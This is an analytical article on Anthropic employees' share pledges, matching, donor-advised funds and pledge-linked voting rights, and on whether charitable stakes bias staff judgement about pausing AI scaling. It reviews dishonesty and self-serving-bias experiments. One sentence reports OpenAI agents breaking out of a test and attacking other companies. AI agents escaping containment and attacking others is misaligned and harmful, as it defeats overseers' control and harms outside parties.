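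The last step is the grant. The donor recommends a charity, and the sponsor almost always agrees. Federal rules set no deadline for this. A private foundation has to pay out about 5% of its assets each year, but a DAF has no minimum, so the shares or the cash can stay in it for decades. Adam Nash, Daffy's chief executive, told KSL that he expects younger donors to give more quickly. He has a commercial interest in saying so, but people who expect AI to transform the world within a few years do have a reason to give soon. The gift stays tied to Anthropic's share price until the sponsor sells the shares or makes the grant.

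### Changing exposure before the listing

While Anthropic was private, staff had few ways to change how much they depended on its share price. They could reduce that dependence by selling shares in a tender offer, but some apparently used the proceeds to exercise more of their options, which put the money back into Anthropic. One employee has said he believes most colleagues who think hard about charitable giving did this.

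It makes sense as tax planning. With ordinary options, an employee owes income tax on the difference between the strike price and the value of the share when she exercises. In the tender of May 2025 the price was $5.61 in today's shares, by Protos' figures. Exercising an option at $2.91 then cost her the strike price plus tax on a gain of $2.70, or a little over $4 at a tax rate of about one half. If she had waited for the listing, she would have owed tax on a gain of $80, and the same option would have cost about $43. (Some options get gentler tax treatment, but early exercise often helps with those too.)

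A donor can give the $4 share from 2025, worth $83 at the listing, without paying tax on the rise, and with a 3:1 match her charities end up with $332. But she has spent cash that would have been safe from a fall in Anthropic's share price. An employee who sold shares in 2025 and kept the money stood to lose less money from a pause. If she later spent it on options, she undid much of that protection, partly in order to give more away.

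Manifund, a charitable funding platform, proposed a way to shift exposure to Anthropic's share price from staff to people outside the company. Manifold Markets' *Proposal Anthropic equity swap* (2025) explains it with two invented donors, Alice and Dave. Alice works at Anthropic and wants to give $100,000 now to MATS, a program that trains AI safety researchers, but all her wealth is in shares she can't sell. Dave works elsewhere, gives away about $200,000 in cash a year and would like some of his giving to grow with Anthropic.

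In one example, Alice puts $25,000 of stock into Manifund and Anthropic matches it 3:1, bringing the total to $100,000. Dave puts in $100,000 in cash. They then swap, so Alice directs the cash to MATS straight away and Dave gets the right to direct the proceeds when Manifund eventually sells the stock. The stock grows fivefold by 2028, and Dave gives away $500,000.

That was too cautious. The price rose almost fifteenfold between the March 2025 funding round and the listing, so Dave would have had about $1.5 million to give, and Alice would have missed all of that growth. The proposal gives her reasons to accept the trade anyway: charities might need the money early, her own values might change by 2028, and she would have a hedge in case Anthropic did badly. It also argues that if Anthropic did well, donors would have so much money later that a dollar now would do more good. If that is right,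 the extra donations from a high share price would do less good than their size suggests.

The swap would also have reduced the conflict of interest, although the proposal doesn't give this as a reason. Once Alice has the cash, a pause at Anthropic can't shrink that gift. It would instead reduce what Dave's charities receive, and Dave has no say in whether Anthropic pauses.

According to a status note from April 2025, Anthropic wasn't very interested in the swap and was working on a different arrangement with DAFs. The swap would have struggled to grow in any case, because staff pledges and the match now total about $75 billion and there are few people like Dave with $200,000 a year. Staff at a listed company need the swap less, since a DAF that is free to sell can get the same result by selling to the public. Until the lock-up ends, though, most of the pledged shares are about as hard to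 sell as Alice's were.

### Votes for pledged shares

Pledging also brings influence inside the company, according to thezvi's close reading of Anthropic's prospectus. Anthropic has created Class E shares for employees other than the co-founders. These shares pay nothing and give votes on a limited set of matters, as NDTV Profit also reports from the prospectus. No other published account confirms that the votes are linked to pledged shares, but thezvi had the full text, and nothing reported elsewhere contradicts him.

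These votes seem to matter mainly for changes to the company's basic structure, including the powers of the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Employees can't use them for ordinary business, such as delaying a model or electing the usual directors. The Class E shares expire when the founders' special voting share does.

If the directors elected by the trust wanted a pause and the founders were determined to stop them, the founders would need employees' votes to overrule the trust. The great majority of those votes would belong to employees who had pledged shares. If votes were exactly proportional to pledged shares, employees with the 3:1 match would have about 64% of the employee votes. An employee who had pledged nothing would have almost no say, however many shares she owned.

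This rule keeps power away from staff who only want to get rich, which is presumably why Anthropic chose it. It also gives the deciding votes to the people with the largest charitable stakes, which is an advantage if a charitable stake biases judgement less than a personal one. The published accounts of the prospectus don't cover whether an employee keeps her votes after she hands over the shares. If she loses them, she has a reason to pledge a great deal but give slowly.

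### OpenAI's donation window

OpenAI has offered its staff much less. For a long time they could not donate their shares, although the company had used the prospect of doing so to attract recruits. The Verge's *OpenAI is finally letting employees donate their equity to charity* reports that the company eventually emailed current and former employees to say that those with eligible shares could join a donation round. A source told the outlet that this came about 18 months late, and the email gave people little time to decide.

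An OpenAI employee who received a six-figure equity package in 2019 might have been able to give millions. But OpenAI is not known to add shares to its employees' gifts. A donor there who gives up the same personal wealth as an Anthropic employee therefore gets at most half as much to charity, or a quarter as much as an Anthropic employee on the old terms.

The delay also affected incentives. An Anthropic employee can pledge shares under a standing plan and know roughly what will happen to them. An OpenAI employee had to wait until the company opened a window to donate hers, and wait longer if she missed the deadline. For those 18 months she kept her whole personal stake, even if she wanted to give shares away.

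## What a pledge does to a donor's incentives

Whether a pledge weakens an employee's interest in a high share price depends on how much she cares about the money she is giving away. If she doesn't care about it at all, the price of her pledged shares stops mattering to her. If she cares about her charities as much as about herself, a 3:1 match gives her a far larger stake in the share price than she had before.

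Suppose a donor's shares are worth E. She pledges a fraction p of them, and her employer adds m shares for each one she gives. She keeps (1 − p)E for herself, and her giving budget is p(1 + m)E. Let a be the value she puts on a charitable dollar compared with a dollar she keeps. If a is 0.1, an extra $10 for her charities is worth as much to her as an extra $1 to spend on herself.

Before the pledge, her total stake is E. Afterwards it is:

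(1 − p)E + a·p(1 + m)E

The donor's total stake is her personal stake plus her charitable stake converted into personal dollars. If the share price falls by 10%, she loses 10% of that total.

Subtracting E shows that the pledge changes her stake by pE[a(1 + m) − 1]. The pledge lowers her stake only if a is below 1/(1 + m). This break-even value is 0.25 with a 3:1 match, 0.5 with a 1:1 match and 1 with no match. The fraction she pledges affects the size of the change but not its direction.

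### An employee with $20 million

Suppose an early employee with $20 million in vested shares pledges half of them with a 3:1 match. She has $10 million left for herself and $40 million to give. If a pause then cut the share price by 60%, a figure chosen only for illustration, she would lose $6 million of her own money and $24 million of her giving budget. Without the pledge, she would lose $12 million of her own money.

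The table shows how large the loss feels to her for different values of a. It also shows this for two other people with $20 million in shares. One is a later employee who pledges a quarter at 1:1, and the other pledges 80% with no match, as the founders have apparently done.

| Value of a charitable dollar (a) | Half pledged at 3:1 | A quarter pledged at 1:1 | 80% pledged, no match | No pledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
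| 0 | $6.0 million | $9.0 million | $2.4 million | $12 million |
| 0.1 | $8.4 million | $9.6 million | $3.4 million | $12 million |
| 0.25 | $12.0 million | $10.5 million | $4.8 million | $12 million |
| 0.5 | $18.0 million | $12.0 million | $7.2 million | $12 million |
| 1 | $30.0 million | $15.0 million | $12.0 million | $12 million |

A pledge like the founders' reduces the stake in continued scaling of anyone who values a dollar for themselves even slightly more than a dollar for charity. A pledge like the early employees' reduces it only for people who care fairly little about charity, and those people seem unlikely to have pledged half their shares.

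Someone who pledges purely for the good the money will do should already be past the break-even value. At a 3:1 match, each dollar she gives up gives her charities $4, and she should accept that trade only if 4a is more than 1. The pledge raises her stake under the same condition, so in this simple model it never reduces such a donor's stake.

Taxes can make a gift worthwhile to a donor even when it leaves her with less reason to want a high share price. A top-bracket Californian who sells an $83 share keeps about $53, and giving it away can cost her as little as $24. With a 3:1 match, her charities get $332. If a is the value she places on a dollar to charity relative to a dollar of her own, the gift is worth making when a is above 0.07 (24/332), and it lowers her stake when a is below 0.16 (53/332). Both are true when a is between those values. With no match, the range is 0.29 to 0.64,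 which is wide enough to include many ordinary generous people.

Other donors may have pledged because their colleagues did, or for the votes that apparently come with pledged shares. They could care very little about the money going to charity (a very low a), in which case a pledge would weaken their stake in continued scaling, as a critic of Anthropic might hope.

The formula also assumes that the whole giving budget stays in Anthropic shares. If a donor-advised fund sells half of the stock and diversifies, the charitable term halves and the break-even value at 3:1 doubles to 0.5. If the fund sells all of it, the gift lowers the donor's stake for any value of a. Few staff can diversify this way before the lock-up ends.

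### Richer donors and richer charities

Someone with $20 million will miss $1 million much less than someone with $2 million would. Economists often assume that well-being rises with the logarithm of wealth, so that losing a given percentage hurts equally at any level. On that assumption, if an employee owns nothing but Anthropic shares, pledging half of them doesn't change her personal stake in the share price. If she has $20 million in shares, pledges half, and the price then falls 60%, her drop from $10 million to $4 million hurts as much as a drop from $20 million to $8 million would have without the pledge.

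The donor probably owns other assets too. If she has $2 million in safe assets, the fall in the share price reduces her wealth from $12 million to $6 million if she has pledged, and from $22 million to $10 million if she hasn't. The pledge then makes the loss feel about 12% smaller, rather than halving it as in the simple model. If extra money loses its value faster than the logarithm implies, the pledge can even make the loss feel larger, because she has less to fall back on.

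This argument fits employees better than founders. A founder who keeps $4 billion and loses half of it can still buy anything he wants. But he could also have bought anything he wanted after falling from $20 billion to $10 billion, so the pledge took away a personal stake that was already small in terms of how he lives. (He might still mind for other reasons, such as his rank among the very rich.)

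Getting richer also raises a, the value a donor places on a charitable dollar relative to her own, because her own dollars become less valuable to her while her charities' dollars don't. An employee with $20 million in shares at the listing price had about $1.35 million in March 2025, according to Protos' price history. If she valued a charitable dollar at 3 cents then, under the logarithmic assumption she values it at about 44 cents now, with no change in her character. As a result, a pledge that would have lowered her stake in 2025 raises it today.

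Charities' need for money also falls as they receive more. GiveWell, a nonprofit, is a useful yardstick because donors who want to save or improve the most lives per dollar already trust it to find charities. It approved $418 million in grants in the year to January 2026 and expects to exceed $1 billion in 2026 (GiveWell 2026). Staff pledges and the match come to about $75 billion, enough for 75 years of grants at $1 billion a year.

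GiveWell could grow further, and donors could also give elsewhere. But Kumar Garg, who runs a nonprofit that matches funders with scientific projects, says in KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* that "deploying philanthropic capital is hard". The same article cites an estimate by Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe that the leading US AI firms could add at least $37 billion a year in intended giving. Anthropic's donors would then compete with one another, and with donors from rival companies, for the same good projects.

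One donor's shares are a tiny part of the pool of charitable funding, but a pause in scaling would shrink the whole pool. The grants that went unfunded would mostly be the weakest. Suppose the good that charities do rises with the square root of their funding, so that four times the money does twice the good. A 60% fall in the pool would then reduce the good done by only 37%. And if everyone else's budget has shrunk, each dollar the donor still has will do more than before.

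Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* reports that Jeff Kaufman, who directs the biosecurity project SecureBio Detection, concluded from the same reasoning that a donor's dollars are worth more to her favourite charities this year if those charities will receive much more money next year. An employee who accepts this should care more about how soon she can sell than about the share price in 2028.

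### Donors who would have given anyway

Some Anthropic staff were never going to keep everything, unlike the employee used for comparison so far. In 2019, two years before Anthropic existed, co-founder Ben Mann published a post explaining why he identified as an effective altruist, according to Transformer. Effective altruism is a movement that urges people to give where their money does the most measurable good. Jared Kaplan recalls that as doctoral students, he and Dario Amodei spent a car journey discussing which charitable causes could do the most good, long before either had much to give.

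If the employee in the example would have given away half her shares anyway, the pledge does not reduce her personal stake. Anthropic's program only adds the match, which raises her giving budget from $10 million to $40 million. If the share price fell 60%, she would still lose $6 million of her own money, but her charities' loss would be $24 million instead of $6 million. Her stake in the share price is therefore higher for any a above zero.

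Most people are probably somewhere in between. Suppose she had already promised 10% of her wealth, or $2 million, a fifth of what she has now pledged. The break-even value at 3:1 then falls from 0.25 to about 0.21. If she would have given half of the pledged shares anyway, it falls to 0.14.

Without a match, the break-even value stays at 1 however much the donor would have given anyway, but the more they would have given, the less the pledge changes their incentives. If a founder always meant to give away 80%, announcing it doesn't change his stake, though it is useful evidence of what he cares about.

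### Who pauses, and for how long

How far the share price would fall depends on the kind of pause. If Anthropic paused alone, customers would move to its rivals, and OpenAI's autumn gives some idea of how quickly that could hurt. OpenAI ended November with about $50 billion in annualised revenue, roughly the same as two months earlier and nearly 20% below its own forecast, according to a Wall Street Journal report in Hindustan Times, *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue*. The report's sources largely blame the lacklustre debut of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 model. A company that released nothing for six months would presumably do no better.

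Investors can lower their valuation of a company when its growth slows, even if it is still growing fast. Anthropic's revenue more than doubled in the second quarter of 2026 and then grew 45% in the third, which is more than most companies grow in a year. The Business Times' *Investors temper Anthropic IPO valuation expectations over revenue growth slowdown* reports that after hearing this, some investors discussed a valuation of $1.5 trillion, a quarter less than the $2 trillion they had expected. Slower growth may not explain the whole drop, because investors also had wider worries about the cost of financing AI.

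If one company paused for a few weeks, it might lose very little. OpenAI paused training of new models in the summer after its agents broke out of a test and attacked other companies, and it later resumed. Its sales grew faster that quarter, helped by a popular new model in September.

A short pause by every developer might also cost little. Joel Brookhart, an analyst at the research firm SemiAnalysis, told the *Los Angeles Times* that he expected no "material slowdown" in growth from such a pause, because current models would go on serving customers (*Talk of AI pause slams Nvidia, AMD and Intel*, 2026). He was speaking two days after Amodei called for a coordinated slowdown.

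Share prices that Monday, 14 September, partly fit his view. Roytburg (2026), in *Wall Street’s AI doomsday trade is here*, reported that Nvidia fell more than 3% and other chipmakers 5% to 6%, while Alphabet rose almost 2%, Microsoft 1.6% and Meta 1.4%. Gil Luria of the investment firm D.A. Davidson told her that if progress slows, the big technology companies can stop building data centres and collect the returns on those they already have. He said their revenue would keep rising while their spending fell, leaving them with more cash, but the chipmakers would lose orders.

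Anthropic is in a worse position than Alphabet here because it rents its computing power and can't cancel most of its contracts. thezvi quotes a Wall Street Journal report that Anthropic owes Google $111 billion and Amazon $110 billion whether or not it uses the capacity. It could switch chips from training to serving customers, but it couldn't save money by building less.

Anthropic wasn't listed in September, so the closest guide to how investors would value an AI developer that paused is SoftBank, a large shareholder in OpenAI. SoftBank fell 11%, but OpenAI's Sam Altman had also just ruled out a stock market listing in 2026, which was itself bad news for SoftBank. SpaceX, xAI's owner, fell only 1.6%, according to The Korea Times' *Global AI stocks fall as industry chiefs call for slowing development* (2026). The day's prices are also weak evidence because oil had passed $108 a barrel,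 interest rates were rising, and Luria doubted that the companies would slow down. If most investors agreed with him, prices reflected only a small chance of a pause and would move further if one happened.

A long pause by every developer could undercut the growth that the share price depends on. At $88.25 a share, investors were paying about 40 times the past year's sales, which Kaush Amin of US Bank Asset Management said "assumes years of rapid growth" (Cyprus Mail, *Anthropic’s post-debut stumble delivers reality check for AI trade*, 2026).

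The price is less extreme relative to current sales. Third-quarter revenue of $16.8 billion comes to about $67 billion a year. At $83 a share, counting all 17 billion potential shares, the company is valued at about 21 times that. A 60% fall would bring the multiple down to about eight, which still seems high for a company that has stopped growing. But sales might keep growing, since many businesses have barely begun to use today's models, and the company would save a great deal of money by not training new ones. A 60% fall is therefore plausible for a pause of several years, but so are falls of 30% and 80%.

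The closest thing to a test came in early November, when US midterm voters backed limits on data centres that would constrain every American developer at once. *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the S&P 500 fell 4.4% and the Nasdaq entered a correction. Investors were discussing a value of $1.2 to $1.3 trillion for Anthropic, down from $1.4 to $1.5 trillion a few weeks earlier, according to *Megroppantak az MI-részvények, befékeztek a befektetők* (2026), a summary of Bloomberg's reporting in the Hungarian newspaper Világgazdaság.

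That is a fall of about 14%, and investors had learned only that limits were more likely. If the vote raised the chance of strict limits by 20 percentage points and caused the whole fall, then strict limits that were sure to happen would cut the value by about 70%. Nobody knows how much the vote raised that chance, and other worries surely contributed to the fall, so the real figure could be much lower. Limits on data centres also differ from a pause in training because they make it harder to serve existing customers.

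The next table applies three guesses to the employee with $10 million for herself and $40 million to give.

| Kind of pause | Assumed fall in price | Loss of her own money | Loss to her giving budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| A few months, every developer | 10% | $1 million | $4 million |
| Six months, Anthropic alone | 40% | $4 million | $16 million |
| Several years, every developer | 60% | $6 million | $24 million |

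A donor's finances give her a strong reason to prefer a short pause by every developer to a pause by Anthropic alone. Concern for safety supports the same preference, since rivals who keep going may build the dangerous system anyway. Amodei's public position that the industry should slow down together fits either motive, so it is poor evidence about whether money has influenced him. A better test would be a case where the two motives conflict, such as a long pause that every developer was ready to join.

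### A donor who counts everyone's lives

The model so far leaves out the reason for pausing. Suppose the employee is impartial, in that she gives equal weight to a life saved by a charity and a life saved by preventing an AI catastrophe. She should then compare the lives her colleagues' giving would have saved with the lives the pause would save.

If a pause wiped out all $75 billion of staff pledges and matching shares, and saving a life cost $5,000, the lost giving would have saved 15 million lives. If an AI catastrophe would kill all 8 billion people alive, cutting its probability by one percentage point would save 80 million lives on average. The pause would therefore make up for the lost giving if it cut the risk by about 0.19 percentage points (15 million divided by 80 million).

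The $5,000 figure is fair for the best charities at their present size. GiveWell's *Our Top Charities* (2025) puts the average cost of saving a life through grants made from 2022 to 2024 at $3,500 for vitamin A supplements, $4,000 for preventive malaria medicine, $4,500 for cash incentives for vaccination and $5,500 for bed nets. Costs vary widely by location, and on its podcast GiveWell gave a range of $1,000 to $8,500 for vitamin A alone.

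Larger sums appear to have achieved less per dollar. Coefficient Giving says in *Allocating $175M to GiveWell's Recommendations for 2026* (2025) that it had previously committed more than $1 billion to GiveWell's recommendations and believes, based on GiveWell's estimates, that the money saved over 100,000 lives. That is roughly $10,000 per life, though some of the grants probably aimed to improve lives in other ways.

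| Giving lost | Cost per life | Lives not saved | Cut in risk that would make up for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| $75 billion | $3,500 | 21 million | 0.27 percentage points |
| $75 billion | $5,000 | 15 million | 0.19 percentage points |
| $75 billion | $10,000 | 7.5 million | 0.09 percentage points |
| $45 billion (60% of the pool) | $5,000 | 9 million | 0.11 percentage points |
| $250 billion (with the founders' pledges and the company's fund) | $5,000 | 50 million | 0.62 percentage points |

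Most of these figures overstate what the money could do, because nobody could spend $75 billion at $5,000 a life. Malaria kills around 600,000 people a year, so saving 15 million lives would mean preventing every malaria death for 25 years. GiveWell aims to make at least $2.5 billion in new malaria grants from 2027 through 2032, and expects to grant over $1 billion in other areas in 2027. Bigger programs could take some of the rest. Gavi, the international vaccine alliance, raised $9 billion of the $11.9 billion it wanted for 2026 to 2030, and its chief executive has estimated that every $1.5 billion of the shortfall will lead to 1.1 million deaths, which works out to about $1,400 a life. But filling the whole gap would use less than 4% of the $75 billion.

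TechCrunch's interviews, as UA.News relays them, suggest that much of the money will go to AI safety research and groups connected with effective altruism rather than to global health. A short pause might also only delay the giving, if the share price recovered afterwards. Some people would still die because of the delay, but far fewer than 15 million.

If Anthropic paused alone, charity as a whole would lose less than Anthropic's donors would, because some of the customers and share value would go to OpenAI, and so in part to the OpenAI Foundation. An impartial donor should subtract the foundation's gain from the loss, but a donor who wants the money to go to her own favourite charities won't.

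Other omissions could raise the threshold. The money for AI safety might reduce the risk of catastrophe, so losing it would cancel some of the pause's benefit. A pause might even increase the risk if it let a more careless developer take the lead. The children whom charities save also have more years left than the average person alive today, so counting years of life instead of lives would raise the threshold to perhaps 0.3 points.

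The largest omission on this side is the benefit AI itself might bring. About 60 million people die each year. If more capable AI would one day prevent a quarter of those deaths, each year of delay would mean 15 million more deaths, as many as the entire $75 billion in donations would prevent. An impartial employee who opposes a pause would make a stronger argument by citing this benefit than by citing her colleagues' donations.

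A donor who gives much weight to future generations, however, would accept a pause for a far smaller cut in risk than 0.19 points, because extinction would also prevent all future lives. Someone who thinks only about people alive today can ignore this, but many effective altruists care about future people too.

The lower she thinks the risk from AI is, the harder the threshold is to meet. If she puts the risk of extinction at 10%, a pause needs to remove only about a fiftieth of it. At 1%, it has to remove nearly a fifth, which is a lot for a delay of a few months. If she puts the risk below 0.19%, no pause could be worth losing $75 billion in donations that would save a life for every $5,000. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who dismisses doomsday scenarios as unfounded, would presumably be in this last group. Most of Anthropic's staff wouldn't be, since their employer warns that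 new models might arrive too fast for it to evaluate and safeguard them, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. A pause would give the company time to do that.

An impartial donor who cares more about charity does not need a larger cut in risk before she accepts a pause. If $5,000 saves a life and she values a charitable dollar at *a* of her own dollars, then she values a stranger's life at 5,000*a* of her own dollars. Raising *a* therefore increases the value she places on the lost giving and on the 8 billion lives by the same factor.

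If the price falls 60%, the pool loses $45 billion. With a at 0.25, the donor counts that as losing $11.25 billion of her own money. She values the 8 billion lives at $10 trillion, so she should want the pause if it cuts the risk by more than 0.11 percentage points. Adding her personal loss of $6 million raises that threshold by less than a ten-thousandth of a percentage point.

The 3:1 match quadruples what an impartial donor can give, but it gives her hardly any reason to oppose a pause that she believes would help. The match is more of a problem when a donor cares about her own giving in particular. She may have spent years planning what to fund, and she may have told a charity to expect her money. She feels the loss of her $24 million in full, but her concern for 8 billion people is nowhere near 8 billion times her concern for one stranger. For her, *a* can be well above 0.25 while she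 gives little weight to the benefits of a pause to everyone else. In that case, the match does increase her reasons to resist a pause.

Even a sincerely impartial donor has to estimate how much a pause would reduce the risk of human extinction, and nobody can measure a change of a tenth of a percentage point in that risk. Two careful colleagues could look at the same test results and disagree, one estimating that a six-month pause would reduce the risk by two percentage points and the other that it would not reduce it at all. But on any trading day, either of them can look up how the pause would affect the giving budget.

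## Experiments on whether people bend their judgement for a good cause

The size of a donor's stake doesn't show whether it would change how she reads a safety test. Psychologists and economists have studied how such stakes influence judgement for decades, though mostly with students and sums of a few dollars. In some experiments, people can lie for money, and the researchers vary who receives it. In others, people try to be honest, and the researchers measure how far their judgement shifts towards the answer that pays.

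### Who gains from the cheating

Wiltermuth (2011), in *Cheating more when the spoils are split*, paid 262 people to unscramble word puzzles and let them mark their own work. He paid only for puzzles solved in order, and the third was close to impossible because its answer was "taguan", a large flying squirrel. None of 30 people solved it in a trial run, so anyone who claimed to have solved it had almost certainly lied. Lying also let them collect payment for the easier puzzles that followed.

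When participants earned $2 a puzzle for themselves, 22% falsely claimed to have solved one. At $1 a puzzle, 27% lied. When each puzzle paid $1 to the participant and $1 to a random stranger, 37% lied, and when the other dollar went to a friend instead, 43% did. But when the full $2 went to a stranger and the participant earned nothing, only 16% lied.

Wiltermuth thinks that sharing the gain gives people an excuse to cheat. They want the money but also want to think well of themselves, and taking it seems less greedy when someone else benefits too. Someone who gains nothing has the same excuse but much less reason to cheat. His participants did rate cheating as slightly less unethical when it also helped another person (5.84 versus 6.10 on a seven-point scale).

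Benefiting someone else seems to excuse cheating only if that person is decent. In another of Wiltermuth's experiments, participants kept two thirds of the money and a stranger got the rest. Cheating rose from 29% to 44%, but only to 32% when the stranger was described as highly prejudiced against racial minorities. Few participants gave away any of their earnings when they had the chance afterwards, and the cheaters were no more generous than anyone else, which suggests that helping the stranger was not their main aim.

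An employee who has pledged half her shares is in much the same position as the people who split the gain. If the result carries over, she could find it easier to bend her judgement than if she had pledged nothing. Someone who had given away all her shares would be less tempted. A charity she chose herself is probably a better excuse than an anonymous stranger.

However, Wiltermuth's evidence is fragile. His main comparisons in all four experiments have p-values of 0.04 or 0.05, close to the usual threshold for statistical significance. In one word-puzzle experiment, he reports 21% for the $2 group in the text but 22.4% in the table, a difference of one person out of 67. Using the table's figure raises the p-value to about 0.08. His two word-puzzle experiments are more convincing together, with a combined p-value of about 0.01, provided he didn't leave out others that failed.

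*Self-serving altruism* (Gino, Ayal and Ariely, 2013) reports larger effects. In the first experiment, 193 students solved number puzzles, and some could shred their answer sheets before reporting a score. Those who could shred reported an average of 11.1 correct answers when working alone, 13.8 when they shared the payment with a partner and 15.9 when they shared it among three. In the second, with 107 students, participants cheated more when a stranger also gained, and the cheaters felt less guilty. In the third, 128 students did mental arithmetic on a computer that would show them the answer unless they pressed a key.

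| Experiment | Only the participant gains | Both gain | Only a stranger gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wiltermuth, equal split (share who lied) | 22% | 37% | 16% |
| Wiltermuth, two thirds to the participant (share who lied) | 29% | 44% | not tested |
| Gino and colleagues, second experiment (share who lied) | 28% | 56% | not tested |
| Gino and colleagues, third experiment (answers seen, out of 20) | 8.4 | 11.3 | 8.2 |

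(The first and third rows use the groups that earned $2 per puzzle.)

There are serious doubts about the source of the figures from Gino and colleagues. In 2023, other researchers accused Gino, then a Harvard professor known for her work on dishonesty, of fabricating data in four other papers. A journal withdrew two of them at Harvard's request, Fortune (2023) reported. Harvard's governing board later revoked her tenure, according to GBH's *Why Do Colleges Rarely Revoke Tenure?* She maintains her innocence and has sued the university, according to Poets & Quants' *After Losing Tenure, Francesca Gino Maintains Her Innocence* (2025).

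*Self-serving altruism* was not among the four papers, and its journal is not known to have retracted it. But there is still reason to doubt its data. A project called Many Co-Authors asked Gino's co-authors where the data in their joint papers came from, and published their answers without checking them. Its entry for this paper, *Paper #90*, records Ayal's answer that Gino was involved in collecting the data for all three experiments. Ariely didn't know, and neither of them ever had the raw data. Ariely's record adds to the doubt. He and Gino co-wrote a 2012 paper that its journal retracted after other researchers showed that car insurance data he had supplied were fabricated. He denies fabricating the data.

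The paper lists 125 degrees of freedom for a test in the second experiment, but a sample of 107 participants allows only 104. This is probably a misprint, because the published averages reproduce the result with 104. This match doesn't show that the data are genuine, however, and it seems safest to give the paper no weight.

Wiltermuth is also connected to the affair, because he co-wrote one of the two withdrawn papers with Gino. The accusations over that paper concern Gino, and nobody seems to have publicly questioned the data in Wiltermuth's 2011 paper, which he wrote alone.

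### When a charity gets the money

These experiments involved strangers rather than charities. *Drawing the line somewhere* (Lewis, Bardis and colleagues, 2012) is closer to charitable giving. It describes an experiment in which 94 students at the University of Bath rolled a die that only they could see. The researchers gave Cancer Research UK 10p for each point a student reported, up to 60p.

Honest students would have reported a six about 17% of the time, but these students did so 24.5% of the time. Lewis and colleagues estimate that 9% would lie about rolling a six, including those who did roll a six but would have lied otherwise. The same calculation gave 2.5% for an earlier experiment elsewhere in which people kept the money.

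That comparison is weak. Lewis and colleagues did not include a group who rolled for themselves, and the most anyone could gain was 60p, compared with $6 in the earlier experiment. They suggest that lying over such a small sum may have felt more acceptable. The estimate also rests on 23 students reporting a six when chance would produce about 16, so the true share of liars could be anywhere from zero to about 20%.

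*Cost-free charity facilitates dishonesty in a dice-rolling experiment* tested the arrangement most like a partial pledge, with money for both the players and a charity. Two players each rolled a die and had a reason to report the same number. Without a charity, the number of matching reports was close to chance. The experimenters conclude that a donation that cost the players nothing encouraged cheating. Most of their players studied biology or psychology. Economics students had cheated in an earlier version of the game without a charity, and the experimenters suggest that these students may care more about the money. Lewis and colleagues also found economics students more willing to lie than psychology students, but they asked only hypothetical questions.

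A German experiment suggests otherwise. In *Between me and we*, Klein, Thielmann and colleagues had people outside universities toss coins in private for €5 a round, split between the player and another participant in proportions that changed from round to round. The other person's gain had some effect on cheating, but the player's own profit had a larger one.

The two results give opposite predictions for an employee who pledges half her shares without a match. Klein and colleagues' results imply that she would be less tempted because her own part of the gain has shrunk, while Wiltermuth's imply that she would be more tempted because she has an excuse. Neither experiment included anything like Anthropic's 3:1 match.

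It is also unclear whether a purely charitable gain tempts people less than a purely personal one. Wiltermuth's 16% is lower than his 22% or 27%, but the groups were too small to rule out chance, and Lewis and colleagues' comparison shows the opposite pattern. These experiments therefore give little support for expecting a complete gift to remove the temptation.

Combining many studies hasn't settled whether people cheat more when others benefit. Data Colada, a blog on research methods, examined *The Truth About Lies*, a 2019 meta-analysis of 558 studies of dishonesty. The meta-analysis mainly tested whether tasks such as coin flips and die rolls lead to the same conclusions, so it provides little evidence on whether cheating depends on who receives the money. Ayal reports that his later work with other colleagues, unpublished at the time, consistently found more cheating when others benefit.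 He co-wrote the disputed paper, so independent replications would be stronger evidence.

### How honest people reach the answer that pays

Experiments on biased judgement are closer to the situation of AI company staff than experiments on cheating. An employee who decides that a worrying test result is probably noise may sincerely believe it, whereas a participant in a cheating experiment who claims to have solved an impossible puzzle knows that she is lying.

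In *Explaining Bargaining Impasse*, Babcock and Loewenstein (1997) describe experiments they ran with colleagues. Pairs of students read the same file on a real lawsuit, in which an injured motorcyclist had sued a driver for $100,000. One student played the motorcyclist and the other the driver, and they tried to agree on a settlement. Before negotiating, each privately guessed what a real judge had awarded and earned a bonus for coming close, so a slanted guess could only lose them money.

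The students' guesses still favoured their own side. When students knew their role before they read the file, those playing the motorcyclist guessed about $18,600 higher than those playing the driver. When they learned their role only after reading, the gap was about $6,900. Of the pairs who learned their roles after reading, 6% failed to settle, compared with 28% of those who knew from the start. The students had nothing to remember but the file, so their role must have affected how they read it.

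Gneezy, Saccardo and colleagues (2020) found a similar pattern in *Bribing the Self*. Participants advised a client on which of two investments to choose and earned a commission for recommending one in particular. They were more likely to recommend the investment that paid the commission if they learned about it before comparing the two than if they learned about it after making up their minds. An adviser who knows about the commission first can let it influence her judgement and still feel that her advice is honest, whereas one who has already decided that the other investment is better has to recommend against her own judgement to earn the commission.

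People can bend their judgement when the evidence is ambiguous. Most people won't believe something just because they would like it to be true; they need reasons. Mixed evidence, unlike clear evidence, offers respectable reasons on both sides. A person with a stake can then accept the convenient ones quickly and examine the others closely, perhaps without ever making a claim they couldn't defend.

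Wiltermuth describes a 1979 study in which participants chose between two rooms showing films. A disabled person was already sitting in one of the rooms. When both rooms showed the same film, slightly more than half joined the disabled person. When the films differed, an overwhelming majority chose the other room. The difference in films gave them a reason they could state without embarrassment. He also cites an experiment in which negotiators misrepresented unfavourable private information more often when it was vague than when it was precise.

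A decision about whether to pause leaves plenty of room for people to bend their judgement, since careful colleagues can read the same test results differently. An employee also learns about her shares years before she sees those results, just as the students knew their role before they opened the file.

To reduce this bias, a company could decide which results would trigger a pause before it runs the test, or have people without shares read the results first. Babcock and Loewenstein found that asking students to list the weaknesses of their own case before negotiating removed most of the gap between the two sides' guesses. Telling students about the bias did not have this effect. They came to expect bias in their opponents but didn't correct their own guesses.

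Neither line of research included people whose gain went to charity, so neither shows whether a charitable stake would bias judgement as much as a personal one. But the students had only $1 at stake for every $10,000 of the settlement, and being on one side of the dispute seems to have been enough to bias their judgement. An employee who has spent years planning to fund malaria nets may feel at least as committed to her side as the students did to theirs.

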